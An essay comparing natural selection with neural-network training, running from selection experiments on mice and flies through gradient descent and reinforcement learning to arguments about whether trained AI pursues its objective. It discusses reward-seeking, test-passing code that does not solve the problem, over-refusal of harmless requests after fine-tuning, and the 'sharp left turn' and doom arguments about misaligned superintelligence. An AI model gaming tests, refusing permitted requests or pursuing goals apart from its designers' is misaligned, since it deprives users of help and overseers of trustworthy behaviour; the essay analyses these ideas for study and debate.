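The HIV resistance that the *CCR5* variant provides is an exaptation, because the variant spread long before HIV existed. Geneticists once dated its rise to the Middle Ages and attributed it to the Black Death. Newer dates are too early for the Black Death to have caused the rise, but plague could still be the cause, since the bacterium had been infecting people in the region for thousands of years before the Black Death.

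Because the method tests for steady trends, it can also miss selection that keeps a variant at a stable frequency. The main cystic fibrosis variant shows no trend, even though two copies cause a serious disease. It may persist because a single copy is useful, as with the sickle-cell variant.

The difficulty is greater for polygenic scores. Over 10,000 years, the score for body fat fell by about 1 standard deviation, while the score for intelligence test results rose by about 0.7 and the score for household income by about 1.1. Stone Age people had no household income, so selection cannot have favoured it. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* states that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier. A variant's best-known effect today may have been a byproduct of a more important one.

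Akbari and colleagues also report that the variants associated with less body fat and lower levels of other diabetes risk factors overlap heavily with those associated with more schooling, higher income and higher test scores. Selection on one of these traits could have changed all of them, as Lande's equation shows. Selection may also have favoured a trait that nobody has measured.

Stratification probably does not explain the trend in scores for schooling. The trend reappeared when the team used effects estimated in East Asians, whose population structure is unrelated to that of Europeans, and was weaker but still present with estimates from families. Hawks raises a different concern, that a score depends on which variants people tend to inherit together. That pattern changes over time, so a score that works in modern Britons may not predict the traits of Bronze Age herders.

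### How much of the genome has a function

A similar confusion between what DNA does and what selection favoured led to a public dispute in 2012. The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) was a large project to map biochemical activity across the human genome. Its researchers announced that they had assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 percent of the genome, and newspapers reported the end of "junk DNA". ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, in at least one type of cell, it showed a reproducible sign of activity, such as being copied into RNA or having a protein attached.

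The biologist Dan Graur and colleagues replied in 2013 that this standard ignored selection. By that standard, a heart's thumping would be one of its functions. ENCODE's definition of function was also weaker than Cummins's, because it did not require the activity to contribute anything to the cell. Nearly half of the human genome comes from transposable elements, sequences that can copy themselves to new places or once could. Some still attract proteins or start RNA production because doing so helped them spread, whether or not it helped their hosts.

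To judge how strongly activity in DNA suggests function, biologists need to know what DNA does when selection has not shaped it. The geneticist Sean Eddy proposed testing random DNA. In 2024 Brendan Camellato and colleagues ran a similar experiment by inserting about 100,000 bases of human DNA, with the sequence reversed, into yeast and mouse stem cells. The yeast copied much of it into RNA, but the mouse cells kept it inactive. Mammalian DNA may therefore be less active by default than some of ENCODE's critics assumed, though the experiment covered only one sequence and one type of mammalian cell.

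Comparing species gives a much lower figure than 80 percent. Where a sequence matters, selection removes harmful mutations, so the sequence changes more slowly than neutral DNA. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues used this difference to estimate that selection is preserving about 8 percent of the human genome. The method can miss DNA that became useful recently, such as the lactase variant, and DNA whose length matters but whose exact sequence does not.

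Harmful mutations provide another argument against the figure of 80 percent. Each child has about 70 new mutations. If 80 percent of the genome depended on its exact sequence, and one in ten mutations there were harmful, each child would have about 5.6 new harmful mutations. In a simple model where each one reduces fitness independently, a couple would need about 2e^5.6, or 540, children to keep the population stable. If 8 percent of the genome depended on its exact sequence, the couple would need about 3.5. The numbers are less extreme if selection mostly removes people who have many harmful mutations, but a large gap remains.

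ENCODE researchers led by Manolis Kellis responded in 2014 that biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence reveal different things, and that the project's maps mattered more than any estimate of how much of the genome is functional. The maps help researchers find DNA that might regulate a gene, but they do not show that selection favoured that DNA's activity.

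## Evidence from selection experiments

In a selection experiment, biologists choose which animals breed and follow their descendants for many generations. They know which trait they selected for, so any other difference from unselected animals kept in the same conditions must be a correlated response or drift. Researchers who train a neural network on a chosen objective have a similar advantage, but those who study wild species or humans do not. Selection experiments therefore show how often someone who saw only the final animals would misidentify the trait the biologists selected for.

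### Mice bred for running

In 1993 Theodore Garland and his colleagues started with 224 laboratory mice from a genetically varied stock. They let the mice mate at random for two generations, then split the descendants into eight lines that never interbreed, each with about ten breeding pairs per generation. They bred four randomly chosen lines for running and kept the other four as controls.

Each young mouse spends six days in a cage with a running wheel, which it can use or ignore. In the selected lines, the team breeds the male and female from each family that ran the most on days five and six, once they were used to the wheel. In the control lines, the team picks a male and a female from each family at random, and in all lines it avoids mating siblings.

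Running distance in the selected lines levelled off between about generations 17 and 27, at 2.5 to 3 times that of the controls. It is still about three times as high after more than 100 generations, according to *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice is not Associated with Reduced Reproductive Success or Lifespan* (Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026). The selected mice cover the extra distance mainly by running faster. At generation 22, they ran 71 percent faster on average than the controls and spent 24 percent more time running, but the difference in time was not significant.

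Khan, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Behavior Evolve First?*, examined what else had changed by the time running levelled off. They gathered 226 statistical comparisons of selected and control mice from generations 20 to 24. Chance alone would make about 11 of these significant, and 68 were:

| Kind of trait | Comparisons | Share significant |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | 10 | 100% |
| Wheel running on days five and six | 26 | 81% |
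| Other measures of wheel running | 8 | 75% |
| Whole-body physiology, such as growth and resting metabolism | 18 | 33% |
| Bones | 51 | 22% |
| Organs, blood and hormones | 26 | 12% |
| Other behaviour | 69 | 10% |
| Physical performance | 7 | 0% |
| Litter size and growth of the young | 11 | 0% |

The team measured each mouse's maximum oxygen use on a treadmill, its sprint speed when chased, and how long it could stay on a rotating rod. The selected mice did no better on any of these measures. Khan and colleagues conclude that the original mice could already run much further than they chose to, and that selection had mainly increased motivation to run.

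Cocaine affected running differently in mice selected for high voluntary wheel running, which suggests a change in how they respond to dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. In *Neurobiology of Mice Selected for High Voluntary Wheel-running Activity*, Rhodes, Gammie and Garland (2005) concluded that the main changes were in the brain, and compared the mice's neurobiology to that of people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

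However, motivation is hard to measure directly. Garland's group tried to train mice to press a lever for time on a wheel. A 90-second reward worked for almost all the control mice but few of the selected ones, while a 30-minute reward worked for nearly all the mice in both groups. Short runs may have become less rewarding to the selected mice.

The performance comparison could also have missed a modest improvement, because an experiment with only eight lines has little statistical power. A study at generation 10 had found that maximum oxygen use was 6 percent higher in selected males, though Khan and colleagues think this may have been a false positive. In later generations the selected mice have consistently had higher maximum oxygen use, and by generation 49 they also had more endurance on a treadmill. Whitehead and colleagues list other differences, including larger hearts and altered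 muscles and tendons.

These results partly support the hypothesis that behaviour evolves first and the body's abilities follow. But by generation 22 the selected mice were already smaller and had different leg bones, so Khan and colleagues think the hypothesis describes the experiment poorly.

### Guessing the target from the result

Suppose a biologist received mice from generation 22 with no wheels and no records. The clearest difference she could find would be in size, so she might conclude that someone had bred them to be small. The hearts and oxygen use of mice from generation 97 would instead suggest breeding for endurance. That guess would be better, but Garland's team never selected on what the mice were able to do. Even with wheels, she could misidentify the selected trait, because at generation 22 five other measures of running separated the lines more clearly than the one the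 team had selected on.

In an experiment on rats, researchers selected instead for how far the animals could run when forced to on a treadmill. After ten generations, the high and low lines differed by 317 percent. Careau, Agnani and colleagues (2026), in *The behaviour–performance continuum*, report that the high-capacity rats also chose to run 33 percent further on wheels. Selection for either the willingness or the ability to run could therefore produce an animal with both.

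The target of selection does not fully explain the other changes either. Khan and colleagues suspect that the selected mice are small because they have more corticosterone, a stress hormone that slows growth. Small size would then be a byproduct. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that small size may instead help the mice run, since marathon runners also tend to be small. In that case there was selection for small size, in Sober's sense, even though the breeders never looked at it. To settle the question, researchers would have to change body size alone and see whether the mice ran further.

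### Separating correlated responses from drift

Each line of mice has an effective population of only about 35 (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024, *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution in Mice?*). By the earlier formula, drift would typically shift a trait by about 0.8 genetic standard deviations in 22 generations, so two lines could easily become quite different without any selection.

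If Garland's team had kept one selected line and one control line, drift would have produced a difference in the predicted direction half the time, as in a comparison of two species. With four of each, all four selected lines would exceed all four controls by chance only 1 time in 70. The team therefore tests the effect of selection by comparing lines rather than individual mice, so the 160 mice in the main sample from generation 22 amount to eight data points. The rat experiment had no replicate lines, so the high-capacity rats' extra voluntary running could be due to drift.

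Some of the mice have calf muscles about half the normal size for their weight because they carry two copies of a variant in a muscle-protein gene. Garland, Morgan and colleagues (2002) found this condition in three of the eight lines. It never affected more than about 10 percent of mice in one control line, but by generation 22 it affected about half the mice in two of the selected lines. *Trade-offs in muscle physiology in selectively bred high runner mice* describes a later sample in which all 6 mice from one of those selected lines and 5 of 11 from the other had small muscles.

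Selection for running does not necessarily shrink the calf muscles, because the other two selected lines have normal muscles and run about as much as the first. Someone who compared only the first line with a single control line might conclude that it does.

Drift alone is an unlikely explanation too. Garland and colleagues estimated that the variant began at about 7 percent of copies of the gene. For half the mice to have two copies, the variant must have reached about 70 percent. Drift would typically change its frequency by about 14 percentage points in that time, so a rise of more than 60 points in two lines is evidence of selection. In the team's own statistical models, selection was also the better explanation for the selected lines but not for the controls.

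Chance and selection probably both contributed. At a frequency of 7 percent, only about 1 mouse in 200 has two copies of the variant, so selection could hardly act on the condition at first, and chance largely determined which lines kept the variant. Where it survived and became more common, selection could spread it. How it helped is unclear, because affected mice did not run further than others at generation 22 and were slower sprinters. They also have larger hearts for their size, which might matter more than the muscles.

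Replicate lines also help researchers interpret the latest results on reproduction. Whitehead and colleagues kept 100 pairs from generation 97 together for life. They expected the selected mice to have fewer young and shorter lives than the controls, but found no significant difference in either. However, the number of pups raised differed among the four control lines and among the four selected lines. With only one line of each kind, researchers could easily have mistaken drift for a harmful or beneficial effect of selection. The mice had plenty of food and no wheels, so the result does not show that heavy running is harmless to reproduction.

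The mice's genomes kept changing after their running levelled off. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (2024) reports that the signs of selection in their DNA were very different in later generations. A genome scan can therefore give different results in different generations, even when the rule for choosing which mice to breed stays the same.

### Fly wings and apparent constraints

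Selection experiments can also test whether selection can change the relationship between two traits. When one wing measurement of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is plotted against another, the points fall close to a single line. Weber (1990), in *Selection on Wing Allometry in Drosophila Melanogaster*, raised flies in four different environments and caught others in seven American states. Wing sizes and proportions varied, but the measurements stayed near the same lines. These consistent relationships looked like a rule of development that selection could not change.

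Weber then bred from the flies furthest from each line, above it in some populations and below it in others. All ten populations responded quickly. After 15 generations, populations selected in opposite directions differed by nearly 15 times the original standard deviation, so each had moved by about half a standard deviation per generation. The flies had plenty of genetic variation in wing proportions, so the constancy of those proportions was not evidence that they could not change.

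The slope of such a line is harder to change than its position. Dreyer et al. (2016) note that selection experiments on slopes produced erratic responses, which fits the idea that development constrains slopes. But in one experiment, 26 generations of selection moved a slope to the edge of the range found among 111 fly species, whose lineages had been separate for at least 50 million years.

If wings can change so easily, something must usually keep them from changing. Weber thought selection keeps them close to the best design for flight. In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) tested for such selection by measuring the wings and reproductive success of 1,806 laboratory flies. Flies with unusual wing shapes had fewer offspring, and this pattern came mostly from the males. But the flies lived in small vials, where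 flying well should hardly matter, and 29 flies that lacked certain wing veins reproduced about as well as the rest.

Brändén and De Lisle conclude that the genes behind unusual wings probably reduce fitness through their effects on other traits. The 29 flies are too few to rule out that abnormal veins moderately reduce fitness themselves, but the argument about vials is convincing. If Brändén and De Lisle are right, wing shape could stay the same for millions of years as a byproduct of selection on other traits. *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings* (2026) suggests that selection acts mainly on wing size, though its evidence does not fully separate size from shape.

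### How far the results apply to humans

Nobody can run a selection experiment on people, and results from laboratory animals may not even apply to wild members of the same species. *Laboratory Evolution Meets Catch-22* (Huey and Rosenzweig, 2009) discusses experiments in which researchers set the conditions and let the animals evolve. Fruit flies selected to survive without water evolved mainly to store more of it, whereas desert flies don't store extra water but lose it more slowly. A fly swollen with water would be easy prey in the wild, but there are no predators in the laboratory.

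In another case, laboratory results conflicted with strong evidence from nature. The fly *Drosophila subobscura* has larger wings further from the equator in Europe, and it evolved the same pattern in North and South America after people accidentally introduced it there. Yet wing size did not evolve to match temperature, the seemingly obvious cause, when researchers kept populations at 13, 18 and 22 °C for several years. Temperature may not be the cause, or it may matter only when flies have to fly any distance. Huey and Rosenzweig add that wild animals, unlike those kept at a constant temperature, can avoid heat by moving.

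Garland's experiment avoids some of these problems by selecting directly on running, but its selection is unusually strong, with only about one in five brothers and one in five sisters breeding. Selection this strong can spread a variant with a large effect on running despite harmful side effects. The experiment is also brief by evolutionary standards, and over longer periods new mutations could reduce the side effects.

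Selection is also less effective in small populations. In a line of 35 mice, drift tends to overwhelm advantages smaller than about 3 percent, compared with 0.01 percent in a population of 10,000. Laboratory lines can therefore lose many slightly useful variants that selection would have spread among early humans.

The mice are still relevant to the argument about human endurance running because selection on a single behaviour changed their bones, hormones and eventually their hearts. The many human features that help with running therefore need not each have been selected for separately. Early humans may also have become more willing to run before they became better at it, but fossils don't preserve evidence of motivation.

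Fingers may have shortened because selection shortened the toes, but Weber's fly experiments show that a genetic tie does not guarantee that a harmful side effect will last. If short fingers had been a serious disadvantage, selection could probably have weakened the tie, as it evidently did in bats. Anyone who explains a long-lasting human trait as a byproduct therefore has to explain why selection did not remove it. The trait may have done little harm, or the genetic variation needed to separate it from the favoured trait may have been missing. Experiments on mice and flies cannot show which was true of human hands, because the genetic covariances may differ in people.

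## How gradient descent compares with natural selection

People who train a neural network choose a training objective, the number that training should reduce or increase. The trained network still ends up with properties nobody aimed for, much as Garland's mice ended up small.

### How training works

A neural network is a calculation that turns an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, into an output, such as the probability that the digit is a 4. The result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which start at random values. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In supervised training, every example comes with a correct answer, and a program repeats these steps many times:

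1. It runs a few examples through the network.
2. It compares the outputs with the correct answers and calculates the objective, in this case a measure of error called the loss.
3. It works out how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. These slopes make up the gradient.
4. It changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In gradient descent, if a parameter is 2, its slope is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

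The network's output on a given input is the closest thing to a trait, and the slope of the loss with respect to that output corresponds to the selection gradient. Variation is harder to match, because selection needs a population of different individuals, while training usually changes a single network. The online essay *Optimisation* (2026) lists gradient descent as a selective process, alongside bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. One reader objected that gradient descent involves no competitors and no culling. Another replied that it chooses among all the small steps available from the current parameters. That description is fair, but the program only calculates what those steps would do, whereas selection acts on variants that already exist, so a population may have to wait for a useful mutation.

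*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (Kaznatcheev and Kording, 2022) instead treats the algorithms that researchers publish each year as the evolving population, and the training of one network as the counterpart of an organism's development. Parameters adjusting to data would then resemble blood vessels growing in response to tissue that needs oxygen. This comparison suits the history of the field, but comparing gradient descent with natural selection is more useful for asking what an objective favours during one training run.

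### Side effects of a training step

Training on one input also changes the output on others, because the same parameters produce all of them. If f is the output, L the loss and η the step size, one step on input x changes the output on another input x′ by approximately

−η × K(x′,x) × ∂L/∂f(x)

K(x′,x) measures how much the outputs for x and x′ depend on the same parameters. It is the sum, over all parameters, of each parameter's effect on the output for x multiplied by its effect on the output for x′. The formula is accurate for small steps.

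Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and outputs a times the first number in its input plus b times the second. Let x be (1, 0) and x′ be (0.6, 0.8), so K(x,x) = 1 and K(x′,x) = 0.6. If η = 0.1 and the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on x is −1, meaning that a higher output would reduce the loss, one step of gradient descent raises the output on x by 0.1. It also raises the output on x′ by 0.06, which is a byproduct because x′ is not in the objective.

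When the objective includes several inputs, the changes in output equal −η times a matrix of K values times a list of the objective's slopes. This has the same form as Lande's equation, with K in place of the genetic covariance matrix G. An output can therefore move in the opposite direction to the one favoured, as arm length did earlier. If the objective also favoured a lower output on x′, with a slope of 0.3, the output on x′ would still rise by 0.03.

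However, K resembles only part of G. Parameters that affect several outputs are like pleiotropic genes, but linkage has no counterpart, since in plain gradient descent no parameter moves just because its neighbour does.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, showed these side effects in a network learning to read handwritten digits. One deliberately large training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to answer "4" both for that image and for an image of a 9, but hardly changed its answer for a 0. The values of K shifted a good deal during training, but after about the first 30 passes through the data, the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable, so side effects could build up over many steps.

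The confusion between similar digits faded near the end of training, presumably because the training set also contained 9s with correct labels. Later steps can correct side effects on inputs that the objective covers, but side effects on other inputs can last.

### Side effects in language models

Companies usually train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the same kind of analysis to propose why fine-tuning can strengthen some false answers. They hypothesize that a model that has learned a response to one question may use phrases or facts from it when answering another.

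*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to models that refuse harmless requests. If a harmless request shares many parameters with a dangerous one, training the model to refuse the dangerous request also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one. The paper applies the formula only to the first token (a word or part of a word) of each response, because each later token also depends on the tokens before it.

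Ren and Sutherland also describe a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training this way for too long can make even the preferred answers less likely. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and a training step pushes down the third. If each answer's score is a separate parameter and the step size is 0.1, the probabilities become about 90.8, 8.4 and 0.8 percent. The step raises the scores of the first two answers in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first score rises much more than the second, and the second answer loses probability along with the third. If the second answer was the preferred one, it has become less likely as a byproduct of pushing down the third.

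### Selection and learning in the Price equation

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives selection and gradient descent from one starting point. The Price equation describes how the average of a trait z changes in a generation:

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here w is relative fitness, Cov is the covariance, E is the average over the population, and Δz is the difference in z between offspring and their parents. Suppose half a population has z = 0 and fitness 0.9, while the other half has z = 1 and fitness 1.1. The covariance is 0.05, so the average z rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If z is 0.01 lower in all offspring than in their parents, the average rises only to 0.54.

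Frank replaces the covariance with a regression of fitness on the traits, which turns the first term into a matrix multiplied by a list of slopes. He then adds a term for noise:

change = M × f + b + ξ

For natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits and f holds their selection gradients. These choices give Lande's equation when the traits are passed on intact. For gradient descent, f holds the slopes of performance with respect to the parameters, and M just multiplies each slope by the step size. The term b covers other systematic changes, such as the momentum that some training methods carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise.

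Frank says that this law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Almost any process of improvement can be written this way, so the shared form is not evidence that selection and training produce similar results. It is more useful for finding how the two differ. In a population, M depends on existing variation, which strong selection uses up. In training, engineers can choose M, and some algorithms keep it large enough for progress to continue.

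### What the differences mean for inference

When a mouse leaves many pups, all the genetic variants it passes on become more common, including useless and harmful ones. Gradient descent instead calculates separately how the loss changes with each parameter. In supervised training, a parameter that does not affect the loss does not change, unless engineers have added a penalty for large parameters. Harmful changes carried along with useful ones, as happens in genomes, are therefore a less likely explanation for a network's properties, and side effects of shared parameters are a more likely one.

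Sweating uses up water and salt, so its persistence suggests a benefit. This kind of evidence is also weaker in neural networks, because most of them do much the same amount of calculation whether or not a particular ability is useful. Training therefore puts little pressure on a network to lose a useless ability, and the ability's survival is only weak evidence that the objective favoured it.

A participant in the online debate *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* points out that a mutation can change a process with millions of consecutive steps, if the body can run it without using many resources. Current neural networks tend toward solutions with relatively few consecutive steps. Evolution and gradient descent could therefore reach different solutions even with the same objective, so what one produces is limited evidence about what the other would produce.

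Engineers can read a network's training objective and inspect its training data, whereas geneticists have to reconstruct past selection pressures and are still unsure why digesting lactose helped. But engineers still face Sober's problem of correlated properties. If every training image of a cow shows grass, a network can reduce its loss by recognising either the cow or the grass, and the objective alone does not determine which it will use. Many models also go through several training stages with different objectives.

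Engineers can save a network's parameters throughout training, which gives them something like a fossil record with intact DNA. They can also train the network again from scratch without the examples they suspect of causing a side effect. If the side effect consistently disappears across repeated runs, those examples probably caused it. Nobody can rerun human evolution without upright walking to see whether fingers still shorten. Fully retraining the largest models is very expensive, however, so this kind of evidence is easier to get from small ones.

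**Chance.** A model's random starting parameters are like the genes of a population's founders, and the random order of its training data acts like genetic drift. The noise in a training step shrinks with the square root of the number of examples in it, as drift does with population size. Chance can have lasting effects if it influences what a model tries first. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes a "rich-get-richer" process in which a model's early strategies can determine which solution it learns.

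A property of one trained network may therefore be an accident of that run. To guard against this, researchers can replicate, as Garland's team did. They can train several networks on each of two objectives, from different random starts, and count each network, rather than each of its answers, as one data point.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score, called the reward, instead of a correct answer. Training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In the simplest method, each attempt changes the parameters as follows:

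change = η × reward × slope of the log probability of what the model did

The reward can act purely as a multiplier in the calculation that updates the parameters, without being part of the model's input. A reward of 2 then has twice the effect of a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 changes nothing.

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than supervised training is. Reward cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never produces, just as selection cannot spread a trait that no organism has. When a single reward covers a long attempt, it strengthens the useless steps along with the useful ones. Over many attempts, the useless steps should tend to lose this advantage because they also appear in failures.

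Reward also contains much less information than a correct answer. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of learning to predict text. Many of a language model's properties may therefore date from before reinforcement learning began, even if reward later made them more common.

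### Whether reward becomes the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI researcher Alex Turner, disputes the common description of reinforcement learning as producing a system that wants reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever calculations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot was not reasoning about the button, the reward could not strengthen such reasoning. The robot may later discover how the button works, but that knowledge does not give it a motive to press the button. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, because pressing it could change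 what the robot cares about.

Turner also considers the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system is rewarded only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Sober's toy has the same structure, with size in place of reward. Turner adds that selection for inclusive genetic fitness did not produce animals that pursue it. Others use this comparison with evolution to forecast how AI will behave.

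He is right that "trained on reward" does not imply "seeks reward". But his argument does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely, and he allowed that it could arise. In 2023 he added that the essay was about methods that learn how to act without a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports a reply from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. For example, a program that searches possible plans for the one with the highest predicted reward is optimising reward.

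Part of the dispute is about words. Turner describes arguing with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had given a talk on the subject. A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant that the training process searches for high reward, while Turner meant that the trained system need not seek it. Turner answered that Bengio's claims had been about trained systems. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) similarly distinguishes a goal as a measure of success from a goal as a state that a system tries to bring about. Reward is a measure of success by design, but whether a trained system comes to pursue it is an empirical question.

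Language models also differ from Turner's robot because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. They may therefore already reason about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and he has since called reward-seeking more likely than he thought then. He still distinguishes reward-seeking from exploiting a badly designed test. A model that writes code to pass the tests without solving the problem gets reward in a way its trainers did not intend, but it may not be pursuing reward for its own sake.

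*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when reward-seeking would spread. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and both approaches improve with practice. On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it works better at the start or improves faster. Adding more tasks helps it if learning to seek reward on one task carries over to others. In the simulations, even very rare reward-seeking could take over if training was varied enough, and the rarer it was, the more tasks it needed.

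This is a good reply to Turner's point about correlated properties. Red objects may accompany reward in one task but not in a thousand different ones, whereas reward is common to all. But general skills such as careful reasoning are also useful across many tasks, so varied training does not favour reward-seeking alone. The simulations assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage in skill on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other approaches. They also assume that getting better at a task directly does not help a reward-seeker do it. The essay calls such assumptions unrealistic and proposes measuring these quantities in small language models.

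## Arguments from human evolution to the behaviour of AI

Researchers who disagree about whether a trained system will pursue its training objective often turn to humans for evidence. Natural selection produced humans, and humans now understand natural selection, so we can ask whether they want what it favoured. Pessimists about AI answer that humans don't, and infer that an AI may not want what its designers trained it for. Optimists point to human desires that have outlasted large changes in how people live.

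### The argument from contraception

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, even when they understand what it is. Many of them use contraception, for example.
3. Training optimises a neural network for its objective in a similar way.

Some researchers use human evolution to argue that a trained AI may not pursue its training objective, even if it fully understands that objective. They call an AI aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intended, so they often summarise the argument as "evolution failed to align humans".

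Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of this argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*. He pointed out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. People have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and they can enjoy sex even when it cannot produce a child. Selection instead produced many separate desires that usually led to reproduction in the conditions in which humans evolved.

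Nate Soares, also of MIRI, later used the comparison to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its alignment does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out his reasoning. When our ancestors became intelligent enough to reason about fitness, they continued to eat and have sex because they enjoyed both, not to increase their fitness. They eventually invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

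Contraception supports the second premise less than it seems to. The writer Kaj Sotala notes that people limited the size of their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, anthropologists recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Having fewer children can even increase fitness, for example when a mother can carry only one small child between camps and would lose both if she tried to raise two.

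Sperm donation is a better example. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children. No ordinary way of life produces nearly as many, yet hardly any men are tempted to do the same. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Few people would agree, so the second premise is true regardless of the history of contraception.

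### Whether fitness is what selection favours

The first premise is harder to assess. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but it also shows how to restate the argument without assuming otherwise, by using fitness in place of the loss.

Sotala raises a more serious objection, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what selection favours. In his example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, and 60 percent of the copies of a colour gene are the pale variant. The breeder breeds from all 36 moths with two copies of the variant, 36 of the 48 with one copy, and 8 of the 16 with none. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each copy of the pale variant leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5, so the pale variant rises to 67.5 percent.

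The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the figures of 45 and 32.5 measure only how strong that selection was. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. In England, birds spared pale moths until soot blackened the trees, then dark ones, then pale ones again when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection favoured different traits at different times. In humans these included a desire to care for children, which most people still have. He thinks training an AI on one constant objective is more like selecting humans to care for their children than like selecting them for fitness, so the human case is, if anything, mildly encouraging.

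Sotala's description fits Sober's distinction, since there was selection for dark colour and fitness was not another trait that helped. But the same is true of training. A particular output may lower the loss at one stage and raise it at another, but the network is trained to reduce the loss at both.

One commenter similarly replied that the breeder's choice of colour determines which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild, differences in survival determine which colour spreads, so survival and reproduction explain every change of direction. The commenter compared this with the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. Training might reward a tactic against weak opponents, then stop rewarding it once stronger opponents could defend against it.

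Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, whereas natural selection can completely reverse which traits it favours. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote spread by killing their rivals. Once all the survivors are immune, selection favours bacteria that save energy by making neither, and the cycle can begin again. This does not refute the commenter, because the bacteria that spread at each stage are still those that leave the most descendants.

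The exchange led Sotala to separate two versions of the argument. In the weaker version, which he accepts, a desire can persist after its consequences have changed, so an AI trained to serve a goal in one setting may not serve it in another. He rejects the stronger claim that human evolution gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to differ unrecognisably from what it was trained to do.

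The commenter thought the weaker version was worrying enough, because old desires can lead to drastically different actions. Fear of death and concern for others led people to eradicate smallpox, which nobody could have attempted for most of history. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the motive. They probably would, but anyone affected by a powerful AI has more reason to care what it does than whether its motives are familiar.

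### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which claims that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. *IABIED Book Review* describes their version, in which two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects humans to care only about reproduction, and so to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to conceive. The other correctly expects them to value things that used to go with reproduction, such as tasty food. Humans later invent sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

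The book then describes a hypothetical chatbot, Mink, trained to delight its users so that they keep paying. Human taste never evolved to reject sucralose, because our ancestors never encountered it. Similarly, Mink's training would never have included whatever Mink turned out to like best. A powerful Mink might prefer strings of nonsense words to any conversation with a delighted user. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an advanced AI's preferences would be practically impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours.

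Sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost no calories, is a good example of Sober's problem. Sweetness and calories usually came together in ancestral food, so liking sweetness helped people get calories. The example shows that a process can instil a desire for something that merely accompanied what mattered, but not how often this happens or how far the desire usually departs from what mattered.

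Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between selection and training. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's central claim about misalignment "barely justified". The AI company Mechanize objects in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on analogy where it needs evidence. It also points out that selection can change only the genome, which contains far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network.

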